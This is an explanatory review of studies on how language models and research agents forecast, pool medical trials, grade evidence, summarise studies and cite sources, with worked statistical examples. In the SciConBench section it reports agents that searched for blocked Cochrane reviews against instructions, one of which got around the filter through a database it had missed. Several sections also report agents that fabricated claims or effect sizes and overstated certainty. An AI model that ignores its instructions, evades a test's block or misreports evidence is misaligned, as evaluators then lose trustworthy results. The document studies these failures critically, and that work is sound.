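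Adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to fit one consistency check improved them on that check but not on others, and didn't reliably make them more accurate against real outcomes. A model that answers 50% to everything would pass several checks, including the one on the heating bill, but it would fail the conditional check because it would give 50% to both events happening together, when its other answers imply 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

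Newer models do better on simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models gave consistent probabilities to the possible outcomes of a single event. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) found that leading models given short sets of records nearly always passed simple checks. Longer reasoning didn't predict consistency on the harder check, the one in the heating example. The most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

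Real forecasts are harder to keep consistent. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had GPT-5.1 search the web separately for each of several related questions, and its answers still conflicted, probably in part because separate searches find different evidence. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and reasoning for related questions together and revise the probabilities. This reduced inconsistency by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the written reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%, so the reasoning contained useful information missing from the probabilities. Asking a model to reconcile the forecasts, without training it to do so, made them fully consistent but 4.0% less accurate.

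These checks, like the search for contradictions among judge models, miss a false premise that a model applies every time. For example, a model that bases all its projections on the clinic estimate of 36,000 could pass every check.

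## Drawing a conclusion from a given set of studies

No later outcome will settle whether vitamin D tablets prevent colds, so readers have to judge an answer by the method used to reach it. In medicine, the standard method is a systematic review. Reviewers decide in advance where to search, which studies are eligible, what to extract from them and how to combine the results, as *MetaSyn* (2026) explains. This stops them from looking at the results first and then choosing whichever defensible analysis gives the answer they want. A meta-analysis is the part of a review that combines several results into one number.

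Finding the studies is hard, but a model can also go wrong when someone hands it all the right ones.

### Weighting trials by precision

Suppose three trials compare vitamin D tablets with a placebo. The risk ratio is the share of people who catch a cold with the tablets divided by the share who catch one with the placebo, so a value below 1 means colds were less common with the tablets. Reviewers combine these ratios as logarithms, because halving a risk and doubling it are then equally far from zero. The standard error describes how much a trial's result would vary by chance if the trial were repeated.

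| Trial | Log risk ratio | Standard error | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 (0.31 to 1.47) | 1.5% |
| B | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 (0.35 to 1.40) | 2.0% |
| C | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.98 (0.89 to 1.08) | 96.5% |

If about 30% of people catch a cold, these standard errors correspond to trials of roughly 60, 75 and 3,700 people.

The basic method weights each trial by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. If trial i has log risk ratio yᵢ and standard error sᵢ, then

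pooled log risk ratio = Σ(yᵢ/sᵢ²) / Σ(1/sᵢ²)

and the standard error of the result is 1/√Σ(1/sᵢ²). The three precisions are 6.25, 8.16 and 400, so the pooled value is −13.36/414.4, or −0.032, with a standard error of 0.049. That gives a risk ratio of 0.97, with a 95% interval of 0.88 to 1.07. A plain average of the three log risk ratios gives 0.77. If 300 in every 1,000 people catch a cold without the tablets, the weighted result implies about 290 with them and the plain average implies 232.

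A model might summarise these trials by writing that all three point to a benefit. That is true, and a program that checks one atomic claim at a time would pass it. But the summary gives a trial of 60 people the same weight as one of 3,700, and it omits that the large trial found almost no benefit. Agreement in direction is also weak evidence with only three trials, because all three would favour the tablets about one time in eight even if the tablets did nothing.

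When reviewers doubt that every trial measured the same effect, they use a random-effects model, which adds an estimate of the variance between trials, τ², to each sᵢ² before computing the weights. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano et al., 2025) reproduces a case from Cochrane, a nonprofit whose volunteers write systematic reviews of health care. Two trials of a cholera vaccine had log risk ratios of −1.43 and −0.60, with standard errors of 0.11 and 0.15. Precision alone would give them weights of 65% and 35% and a risk ratio of 0.32 (0.27 to 0.38). But the trials differ by far more than chance would explain. The reviewers estimated τ² at 0.33, which made the weights nearly equal and the risk ratio much less certain, at 0.36 (0.16 to 0.81).

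For the vitamin D trials, the pooled risk ratio depends a little on the method used to estimate τ². One common method gives a τ² of zero, which leaves the risk ratio at 0.97. Another gives 0.011, which changes the risk ratio to 0.93 (0.75 to 1.15). Reviewers could defend either method. A plain average would make sense only if the true effects differed so much that trial size hardly mattered, and there is no sign of that in these three results.

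### Grading certainty

The interval around a pooled estimate allows for chance but not for badly run trials. Reviewers usually judge the rest with GRADE, a scheme that rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They rate each outcome separately, as the guideline-drafting system *GUIDE* (2026) also does. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

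- Risk of bias, for example because many participants dropped out.
- Inconsistency, when studies disagree by more than chance would explain.
- Indirectness, when the studies examined different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question.
- Imprecision, when the interval is too wide to act on.
- Reporting bias, when unfavourable results have probably gone unpublished.

They can also raise it, for instance when an effect is very large.

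The flaw in the clinic reply is indirectness, which precision weighting does not correct. If trial C had enrolled only army recruits, they would account for 96.5% of the weight in the pooled estimate, and the estimate's narrow interval would make it look more reliable for everyone else than it is.

The grade also determines how reviewers word a conclusion. With high certainty they write that a treatment reduces colds, with moderate certainty that it "probably" does, with low certainty that it "may", and with very low certainty that the effect is very uncertain. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested whether models follow this convention, using 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four open models answered each question three times. They searched for evidence themselves and usually found the Cochrane review, so they mostly just had to report a grade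 that reviewers had already assigned.

Even so, 19% to 33% of answers failed on wording, depending on the model. In about nine in ten of these failures, the model named an acceptable grade but described the effect in words that didn't match it. In 78% of cases the wording was too strong, such as saying without qualification that a treatment "makes little or no difference" when the evidence was of low certainty. A reader who skipped the grade would come away overconfident.

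When Gumus hid the reviews, however, 10 of the 17 failed answers that an AI coder examined stated a lower certainty than the reviewers had, and 2 overclaimed. The sample is small and deliberately includes many of the worst answers. Physicians also haven't finished checking the scoring criteria, though a second judge model gave almost the same rate of wording failures.

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, found that 22 open models did no better than chance when they read a single clinical claim and stated how strong the evidence for it was. But about 96% of the graded claims came from individual trials, and their grades depended on how each trial's risk-of-bias score ranked against the others in the dataset, which nobody could work out from the claim alone. The result is a good reason not to ask a model for a grade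 without showing it the studies, but it is weak evidence about how well a model grades studies it can read.

### The same studies as the reviewers

MedEvidence, a benchmark that Polzak and colleagues released in May 2025, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. For each question, the model receives the studies behind the reviewers' conclusion and judges how an outcome with one treatment compares with the same outcome with another. It chooses one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. Annotators kept a question only if at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis came from studies whose available text included usable numbers.

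DeepSeek V3, the best of 24 models, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. No model reached 60% even on questions with a single study, so conflicts between studies can't explain all of the errors.

Models did worst where reviewers had judged the effect uncertain, often answering "no difference" instead. Trials A and C show how the two answers differ. Neither trial found a statistically significant effect, but Trial C's interval rules out any large effect, so it supports the conclusion that the tablets make little difference. Trial A's interval runs from a 69% reduction in colds to a 47% increase, so the effect remains uncertain.

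All 24 models gave the wrong answer to a question comparing daily coronavirus testing in schools with ten days of isolation. DeepSeek V3 found an infection rate ratio of 0.96 (0.75 to 1.22) and answered "no difference". The reviewers had called the effect uncertain because the interval was wide and many staff test results were missing. The model had the full text but mentioned neither problem. It also used the figure for infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections.

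On another question that every model got wrong, DeepSeek V3 argued that methylphenidate relieves fatigue in Parkinson's disease because fatigue fell significantly in treated patients but not in the placebo group. The reviewers found no difference between the drug and the placebo. The argument is plausible, but the model compared two significance tests when it should have compared the two groups. Suppose fatigue falls by 6 points with the drug and by 4 with the placebo, each with a standard error of 2.5. The first fall is significant and the second isn't, yet the difference between them is only 2 points, with a standard error of 3.5.

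DeepSeek V3 could also be too cautious. Given two studies of surgical drainage that seemed to conflict, it described the conflict accurately and answered "uncertain effect". The reviewers had pooled the studies and found no significant difference.

That last case also shows a weakness in the answer key. Annotators recorded "no difference" whenever reviewers wrote that there was "no significant difference", the same confusion for which models lose marks elsewhere. Two reviews with equally wide intervals could therefore have different correct answers, depending on how the reviewers phrased the result. This probably explains some of the models' errors on uncertain effects, but not the one about school testing, where the reviewers gave their reasons.

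The models also had less to read than the reviewers. They had full text for only 114 of the 329 articles, and abstracts rarely include the details that reveal bias. The best models usually did better with full text.

#### Asking for a grade

Polzak and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to act as a Cochrane author, summarise each study's design and population, and grade its evidence. Models still did worse on questions where the evidence was less certain. The prompt helped the five weakest models but hurt several of the strongest, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%.

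The way the model was prompted weakens the case that models can't grade evidence. The prompt supplied a table that ranks individual studies mainly by type, with randomised trials near the top. Most of the studies in these reviews are randomised trials, so the table would separate them poorly. It also doesn't account for inconsistency between studies or indirectness. In addition, the prompt made the model answer from its own summaries, which could leave out numbers it needed. A fairer test would give the model GRADE's five reasons for downgrading evidence and ask it to apply them to all the studies together.

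#### Agreement between studies

Accuracy also rose with the share of studies that agreed with the reviewers' answer. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions where all the studies agreed with the reviewers and on 41% where none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models lack scepticism.

The comparison is partly circular. The researchers decided whether a study agreed with the reviewers by having DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone and checking whether its answer matched theirs. On a question with one study, "full agreement" therefore means little more than that DeepSeek V3 had already answered correctly. The other models' scores followed the same pattern and are less affected by this circularity, although different models often make the same mistakes.

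The low scores may also arise because models judge studies one at a time instead of pooling them. Suppose four trials each find a log risk ratio of −0.30 with a standard error of 0.20. None is significant alone, so a model that reads them separately might answer "no difference" for each. Pooled, they give a risk ratio of 0.74 (95% CI 0.61 to 0.90), which is a clear benefit. A model that counts significant studies will miss this benefit however sceptical it is, but it can avoid the error by using a statistics program to pool the results.

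### Newer models and unreliable evidence

Nobody appears to have published full MedEvidence scores for the leading models of late 2026. The nearest results are for models from 2025. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found that GPT-5 beat the much smaller GPT-4o-mini by only 2% to 6% on questions about systematic reviews, and that both were weaker at classifying the quality of evidence.

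Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, reused 203 MedEvidence questions that had a definite answer. They replaced the treatment in both the question and the studies with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a poison. For example, a model might read a trial in which patients with high blood pressure received a SIM card. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly gave the answer that the altered evidence supported. When the prompt urged scepticism, no model chose "uncertain" much more often than it had with the real treatments, and the average increases were below 13 percentage points.

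A model that draws a conclusion from the studies it is given is arguably following the instructions, and Mo and colleagues accept that it's unclear where the line should be. But some of the models' reasoning traces described the treatment as absurd and then explained it away, in one case by suggesting that the SIM card might be a flat, absorbable material. A reviewer would suspect an error or fraud in such a trial and leave it out.

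In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had models write a conclusion instead of choosing one. Given the abstracts of all the studies in a meta-analysis, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 3.16 out of 5 for how well its conclusion matched the published one. Given only the meta-analysis's title and prompted to reason in steps, it scored 2.90. Much of its performance may therefore have come from what it had learned in training about the subject or the published meta-analysis itself. When the researchers reversed the claims in every abstract, all the models' scores fell to about 1.

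Ha and colleagues call this a failure to reject false evidence. The result also shows that the models used the abstracts, since ignoring them would have left the scores unchanged. If every available study reports that a treatment fails, a careful reviewer without other knowledge would conclude that it fails. A better test would reverse one abstract in ten and check whether the model detects the inconsistency.

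### Summaries that claim more than the study found

Models often summarise studies before combining them, as the grading prompt in MedEvidence required. If a summary drops the limits on a finding, the later steps can't restore them. Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often this loss occurs in 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles.

Two researchers coded every original and every summary as either "restricted" or "generalised". A text counted as generalised if it stated any result as a claim about a whole category, in the present tense or as a recommendation. A generalised summary of a restricted original counted as an overgeneralisation. A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from models, recoded 100 of the texts and agreed well with the first two (kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.79 and 0.95).

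The table shows how often the newer models overgeneralised 100 medical abstracts. One version of the prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and another told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. Twenty of the abstracts were already generalised, so the highest possible rate was 80%.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
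| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse overall, with an odds ratio of 1.90 (1.11 to 3.26), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may lead models to produce them, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, reduced the problem.

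The data don't show that experts who summarised the same full articles for a medical newsletter generalised more than the articles did. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is an overstatement, because odds grow much faster than probabilities when an event is common. It makes the same mistake in describing Llama 3.3 70B's summaries as 39 times as likely as the abstracts to generalise. Among the medical texts, 20% of the abstracts generalised, compared with 89% of Llama's summaries, which is about four and a half times the share.

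Some of these changes do much more harm than others. One trial had found that two specific weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients, leaving out the doses, the period and the comparison. ChatGPT, summarising a different study, changed "did not" to "does not" in a finding that caffeinated coffee did not cause significantly more extra heartbeats. Many careful writers would make that change without meaning to claim more. The researchers counted both as overgeneralisations, but didn't assess whether the evidence supported the broader claims.

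Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, similarly objects that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for. A patient who wants to know whether a drug works has different needs from a reviewer who is about to pool the result. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a follow-up, finds that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret broad statements of this kind differently. This makes the change of wording riskier, since a reader may take a sentence more broadly than its author meant it. The follow-up isn't a replication, and there seems to be no published repeat of the original study with current models, so the rates in the table describe early 2025. For a synthesis, it is safest to extract numbers, populations and follow-up periods from the studies themselves and not use the summaries.

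### An automated meta-analysis

In *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models plan a review, search for papers, decide which are eligible and extract the statistics. A language model then checks each extracted number against the paper, and ordinary code converts the results to a common scale and pools them with a random-effects model. A run in July 2026 took about half an hour and cost around $1.50.

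The researchers compared it with a published meta-analysis by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel on whether messages written by language models persuade people more than messages written by humans. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in units of the standard deviation. Positive values mean the models were more persuasive.

| | Human reviewers | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
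| Studies | 7 | 8 |
| Effect sizes | 12 | 20 |
| Pooled g | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| 95% interval | −0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |

The human reviewers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between models and people, while AutoSynthesis found that models are more persuasive. Taherinezhad and colleagues regard these results as close agreement because the intervals overlap and the estimates differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance from earlier work on reanalysis. But the intervals overlap only from 0.059 to 0.093, about a fifth of the system's interval. And when an estimate is as close to zero as 0.020, anything from a moderate advantage for humans to a moderate advantage for models would count as agreement under a tolerance of 0.20.

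AutoSynthesis's result may still be closer to the truth than the human reviewers' result. AutoSynthesis included a study published after the human reviewers' search ended, and later experiments, such as those by Hackenburg's team with expert debaters, have found a clear advantage for AI. The human result used as the reference answer can go out of date on a subject that changes this fast.

The comparison most directly tests how well AutoSynthesis searched for and selected studies. AutoSynthesis included five of the seven studies that the human reviewers used. It failed to find one and couldn't obtain the full text of another. Of the three studies it added, one was too recent for the human review, one was a preprint from a site the reviewers hadn't searched, and one was included by mistake, because it measured which messages people preferred and not whether the messages persuaded them.

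The researchers' own figures cast doubt on their claim that these differences in retrieval explain most of the gap between the pooled results. The system's estimate stayed between about 0.13 and 0.16 whichever single study was left out, so the study it included by mistake can't explain the gap. Seven effect sizes that both reviews had taken from the same studies correlated at only 0.69, whereas perfect extractions of the same results would correlate at 1. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since a paper often reports several outcomes and reviewers can reasonably choose different ones, but seven pairs are too few to tell how much.

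The comparison hardly tests the pooling, because the program code and the human reviewers used different inputs. Running the code on the human reviewers' 12 effect sizes would show whether it reproduces 0.020. Running the extraction step on their seven papers would show how much of the gap comes from reading the papers and how much from choosing them. The system's interval may also be too narrow. Its 20 effect sizes come from eight studies, and errors in results from the same study tend to be correlated, but the methods section describes no correction for this. The paper reports only this one comparison in detail, so it can't show how the system would do on a medical question.

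It also doesn't test a certainty grade, because AutoSynthesis assesses the risk of bias in each study but doesn't rate the certainty of the pooled result. *MetaRigor* (2026), another automated system, adds a stage that applies GRADE's five domains to each outcome and limits how far the overall rating can depart from them. There were at least two reasons to lower the certainty of the persuasion result. Effects varied between studies far more than chance would explain, and small studies gave systematically different results from large ones. AutoSynthesis reported both, but a reader who sees only "0.143, p < 0.001" wouldn't know about either.

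## Research agents that gather and summarise their own evidence

AutoSynthesis follows the fixed stages of a systematic review. Most research agents, such as the "deep research" products from OpenAI and Google, instead decide for themselves what to look for next. They plan a search, read what they find, make notes and plan again, often many times, and then write a report with citations.

Suppose the health official asks an agent how many people in the city need treatment and how many nurses to hire. The agent might work like this:

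1. It plans to find the city's population and the share of people who need treatment.
2. It searches, and the clinic study comes up first.
3. It reads the study and notes that "3% of people need treatment", leaving out that these people were clinic visitors.
4. It multiplies, notes that 36,000 residents need treatment, and searches for staffing levels in programmes of that size.
5. It reads that such programmes employ one nurse for every 300 patients.
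6. It writes a report recommending 120 nurses.

The agent makes the mistake in step 3 and bases a new search on it in step 4. It then reads about programmes for 36,000 patients, which is unlikely to cast doubt on the number. If 9,000 residents need treatment, the city should hire 30 nurses.

The agent could catch the mistake by checking the study, but it may never have had the full text. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tested agents whose browsing tool uses a small model to condense each web page before the agent reads it. If the small model drops the word "visitors", the agent has no indication that anything is missing.

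Agents recover from other mistakes quite well. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counted tool errors, such as searching Wikipedia for a physics preprint, made by the open model MiroThinker-30B. On one set of multi-step questions, 72% of the model's steps contained such an error, yet it answered 63% of the questions correctly. On a harder set, only 25% of steps contained one and it answered 17% correctly. The questions differ too much for a fair comparison, but the agent could clearly carry on after a failed search. A failed search usually returns an error message or no results, so the agent tries something else, whereas a false note looks the same to it as a true one.

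### Counting errors at each stage

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined the whole process instead of only the final report. They collected the plans, searches and notes that six agents displayed while working, and split them into single actions and atomic claims. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, measures four types of error:

- **Grounding.** The agent makes a claim that nothing it retrieved supports (fabrication), or cites a page that doesn't support the claim when another retrieved page does (misattribution). The score for each is its share of all claims.
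- **Noise.** The agent finds relevant passages but neglects them and uses less relevant ones.
- **Intent.** The agent does something that departs from the question, or never addresses one of the question's conditions. The scores are the share of actions that depart and the share of conditions left out.
- **Propagation.** The agent plans an action on the basis of an earlier false claim. The score is the share of actions that do this.

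The noise score takes more work. The researchers group similar passages into clusters and rank the clusters by relevance to the question. Each cluster that the agent ignores gets a penalty of

S × N / R

where S is the number of passages in the cluster, R is its rank (1 is the most relevant) and N is the number of lower-ranked clusters that the agent did use. They add up the penalties and divide by the approximate worst case, in which the agent ignores the same number of clusters from the top of the ranking.

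Suppose the clinic agent retrieves four clusters and uses only the second and third. The first cluster, which is the most relevant, has three passages about who visits clinics, and the second has two passages. Ignoring the first cluster adds a penalty of 3 × 2 / 1 = 6 points. Ignoring the fourth adds no penalty because the agent used nothing below it. Ignoring the top two clusters would have given a penalty of 6 + 2 = 8 points, so the noise score is 6/8, or 0.75.

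Zhan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult tasks. From 322 candidate questions, they kept the 75 on which two other agents made the most errors. They then added 25 questions in which they had changed a detail so that no answer existed. The error rates below are therefore probably higher than they would be on ordinary requests.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Noise score | Conditions left out | Actions based on false claims |
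|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | not visible | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 28.5% | 0.9% |

No agent did best on every measure. Salesforce's agent, the only open-source one, neglected the least evidence, plausibly because it retrieved less. But it also misattributed the most claims and left out the most conditions.

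Small differences in the fabrication column may not mean much. The claim checker was right 87.3% of the time on scientific claims with known labels, so its error rate is about as large as the rates it reports. It was also instructed to count doubtful claims as supported, which would make the reported rates too low. Two annotators audited 20 trajectories (the full records of an agent's work on a task), and the team revised its prompts until the share of items with discrepancies fell from 71% to 4%. The team appears to have reused the same 20 trajectories, so the 4% may not hold for new ones.

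The checker is also better at finding invented claims than bad inferences. If it can't find support for one of an agent's working notes, it checks whether the note is a reasonable inference from claims that already passed, so the note that 36,000 residents need treatment would probably pass.

Fifty of the tasks were short-answer questions, and half of these had been altered so that they had no answer. Gemini's agent never recognised an unanswerable question. Salesforce's agent recognised 80% of them but answered none of the real questions correctly. OpenAI's agent got 28% of each kind right. Salesforce's agent still had the highest overall score, at 40%, but an agent that declined every question would have scored 50%.

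### How far an early error spreads

The propagation rates in the last column of the table are small, but they are shares of all actions, and agents in the audited trajectories averaged about 155 actions per task. The rates therefore amount to between one affected action in every three tasks and nearly three in every task. Even one can change the result. A single search based on 36,000 patients led the clinic agent to its figure of 120 nurses.

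In a second analysis, Zhan and colleagues nevertheless describe a "domino effect". They examined the three agents that displayed enough of their work, and linked two errors whenever the earlier error implied the later one or a later action relied on the earlier error. In Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the work.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the error that starts a chain is always its earliest. If two linked errors fell at random points in a trajectory, the earlier one would be in the first third about 56% of the time, and the figure would be higher for longer chains. The links don't establish causation either, since an agent may make two similar false claims because it misread the same page twice. The nurse example shows how an early error could spread, but these figures don't show that early errors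 are especially likely to do so.

The same paper reports that agents neglect evidence that appears only once, but this result may come entirely from how the researchers counted. Among the most relevant clusters of passages, agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. The researchers counted a cluster as used if the agent used any passage in it, so a larger cluster had more chances to count. If an agent used each passage with a probability of 16%, regardless of how often its content was repeated, it would ignore 84% of single passages and about 70% of pairs, which is a larger gap than the paper reports. Real neglect of such evidence would be a serious problem for a synthesis, where a single trial that found no effect may be the most important evidence.

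Agents also used fewer passages as their work went on, even though the passages they retrieved tended to become more relevant. Zhan and colleagues suggest that agents settle on their first findings. Agents may also need less evidence once they have an answer, which would be harmless if the answer were right.

Writing the report adds more errors. In the study of tool errors, Yu and colleagues also had a judge model examine 100 reports from each of two open research systems. Step Deep Research filled gaps with poorly supported material in 80 reports, and Open Deep Research did so in 25. Open Deep Research more often lost track of the instructions, in 51 reports compared with 7. However, the judge was GPT-5, which also ran Open Deep Research, so it may have been too lenient towards writing like its own. The study counts each type of error but doesn't trace whether one led to another.

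### Cochrane questions with the reviews blocked

SciConBench, Jung and colleagues' benchmark, requires agents to find studies themselves, whereas MedEvidence gave models the studies that reviewers had used. By October 2026 it had 9,214 questions, each based on the stated objectives of a Cochrane review, with the review's conclusions as the reference answer. The main test used only the 268 reviews published after the training cutoffs of the first eight systems.

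An agent with a search engine can find the review and copy its conclusion. To prevent this, the researchers' "clean room" removes results from Cochrane's website, results with "Cochrane" or the review's name in the title, and anything newer than the review. It also blocks any web page that contains the word "Cochrane". Agents searched for the reviews despite instructions not to use them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recalled one review's identifier and used it to fetch the article from a database that the filter had missed. The researchers then closed that gap.

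A program splits each conclusion into atomic claims, and a judge model labels each one as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or neither. The precision score is

precision = (supported / all claims) × (1 − contradicted / all claims)

Suppose a conclusion makes ten claims, of which the review supports six and contradicts two. Its precision is the share supported times the share not contradicted, or 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the review had not mentioned those two claims, precision would be 0.6, so contradicting the review lowers precision more than going beyond it. Recall is the share of the reviewers' own points that the conclusion covers. If it covers four out of ten, recall is 0.4, and the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.48 × 0.4 / 0.88, or 0.44.

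The table shows F1 scores for five of the systems.

| System | No search | Open search | Search with reviews blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | not tested | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored highest of the eight systems with the reviews blocked, at 0.337. Blocking lowered every system's score, by between 0.020 and 0.172. A filter this broad also removes some legitimate evidence, but in a manual check of 150 tool outputs, about 93% of what it blocked revealed the answer. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from losing access to the finished review.

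With the reviews blocked, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than when they couldn't search, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about the same. Finding and reading the underlying studies added almost nothing to what these models had learned in training. Some of that knowledge may also have come from Cochrane, because many new reviews update older ones that could have been in the training data.

In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 on 185 more recent reviews, while six other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. GPT-6.1 Sol's improvement over the earlier score of 0.337 could come partly from easier questions, since the reviews were different.

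#### What a low score means

The reviews supported 45% of o3-deep-research's claims, contradicted 6% and neither supported nor contradicted the other 49%, so a score of 0.337 doesn't mean that two-thirds of what the agent wrote was false. Any true claim that the review doesn't mention falls in the last group and counts against the agent. There could be many such claims, because the agent made about 30 per answer and the reviewers' conclusions contained only about 10. The judge also seems to have compared claims only with the review's abstract and plain-language summary, so it could reject a claim that appears elsewhere in the review.

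Recall doesn't have this problem, and it was low as well. On average, o3-deep-research covered 34% of the reviewers' points.

Nobody knows what score a second team of human reviewers would get. When Jung and colleagues entered the review authors' own conclusions as answers, those conclusions scored 0.95, so the scoring process itself lowers scores only slightly. But an independent team might reach the same verdict and mention different details, which would lower its score.

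Experts also disagree about the labels. Two doctors agreed on 69% of precision labels (kappa 0.52) and 83% of recall labels (kappa 0.66). The judge model agreed with each doctor about as often as they agreed with each other. Its reported accuracy is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose its settings on the same 123 labelled claims they used to measure it. The chosen setting scored 0.837, while making the judge's output slightly more or less random gave 0.728 and 0.743, a difference of five or six claims.

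#### Failures found by hand

Jung and colleagues read 30 conclusions to identify the kinds of mistake behind the scores. Some overstated the evidence. For example, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed that the DASH diet, which doctors recommend for high blood pressure, reduced heart disease and its risk factors more than usual diets did. The Cochrane review called the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive and rated the evidence as low or very low in certainty.

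Other conclusions were too general. One about children with obesity reported consistent improvements in activity, diet and knowledge, but the review's more cautious point was that the programmes "may slightly improve" quality of life.

The researchers' example of a reversed finding, about surgery for bleeding in the brain, is less clear-cut. The review concluded that removing the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths, while o3-deep-research wrote that large trials had found no significant benefit from early open surgery. Both statements could be true, because open surgery is only one way to remove a clot. The agent's statement would still mislead someone who asked about surgery in general.

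In a separate reading of 20 agent logs, agents failed in drawing the conclusion in 18 and in finding or choosing sources in 6. They claimed that a treatment worked when the evidence was "very uncertain", sometimes even though they had retrieved the Cochrane review itself. They also gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. Twenty logs are too few to give reliable rates, but the pattern fits the MedEvidence results, where models made similar mistakes when given the right studies.

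#### Products that people already use

The team put the same 268 questions to three products without blocking anything. OpenEvidence, which many American clinicians use, scored 0.522. Google's AI Overview scored 0.384 and its AI Mode 0.361. For each product, more than half the answers contained at least one claim that contradicted the review.

That last figure is easy to misread because OpenEvidence's answers were long. They contained at least 28 claims on average, and the reviews contradicted 3% of those claims. Even if the contradictions were random, more than half of all answers that long would contain at least one. A single labelling mistake by the judge is also enough to count an answer as containing a contradiction. OpenEvidence covered only about half of the reviewers' points when the reviews were available for it to find, which matters more.

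### Three faults in a citation

Research agents attach a link to nearly everything they write, which makes their reports look easy to check. However, some kinds of citation error are harder to check for than others.

| Fault | In a report on the clinic question | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | The report cites a city health survey that nobody carried out | Look for the source |
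| The source doesn't say what the report claims | The report cites the clinic study for "3% of residents" | Read the source |
| The source says it, but it doesn't justify the conclusion | The report correctly cites "3% of clinic visitors", then applies the rate to everyone | Work through the argument |

#### Sources that don't exist

A program can find most invented links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links in answers from ten systems, all from 2025 or earlier. It counted a link as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, 3% to 13% of each system's links were invented.

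The researchers describe these rates as a lower bound, partly because they didn't count links that block automated visitors. But when they opened such links in a real browser, 99.7% worked, so leaving them out hardly lowers the count. They also counted a real page as invented if it went offline before the archive copied it, which makes the rates too high.

The two research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. Gemini's agent accounts for almost all of this difference, because it invented 13.3% of its links and supplied nearly three-quarters of the two agents' combined total. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than six of the eight models with ordinary search.

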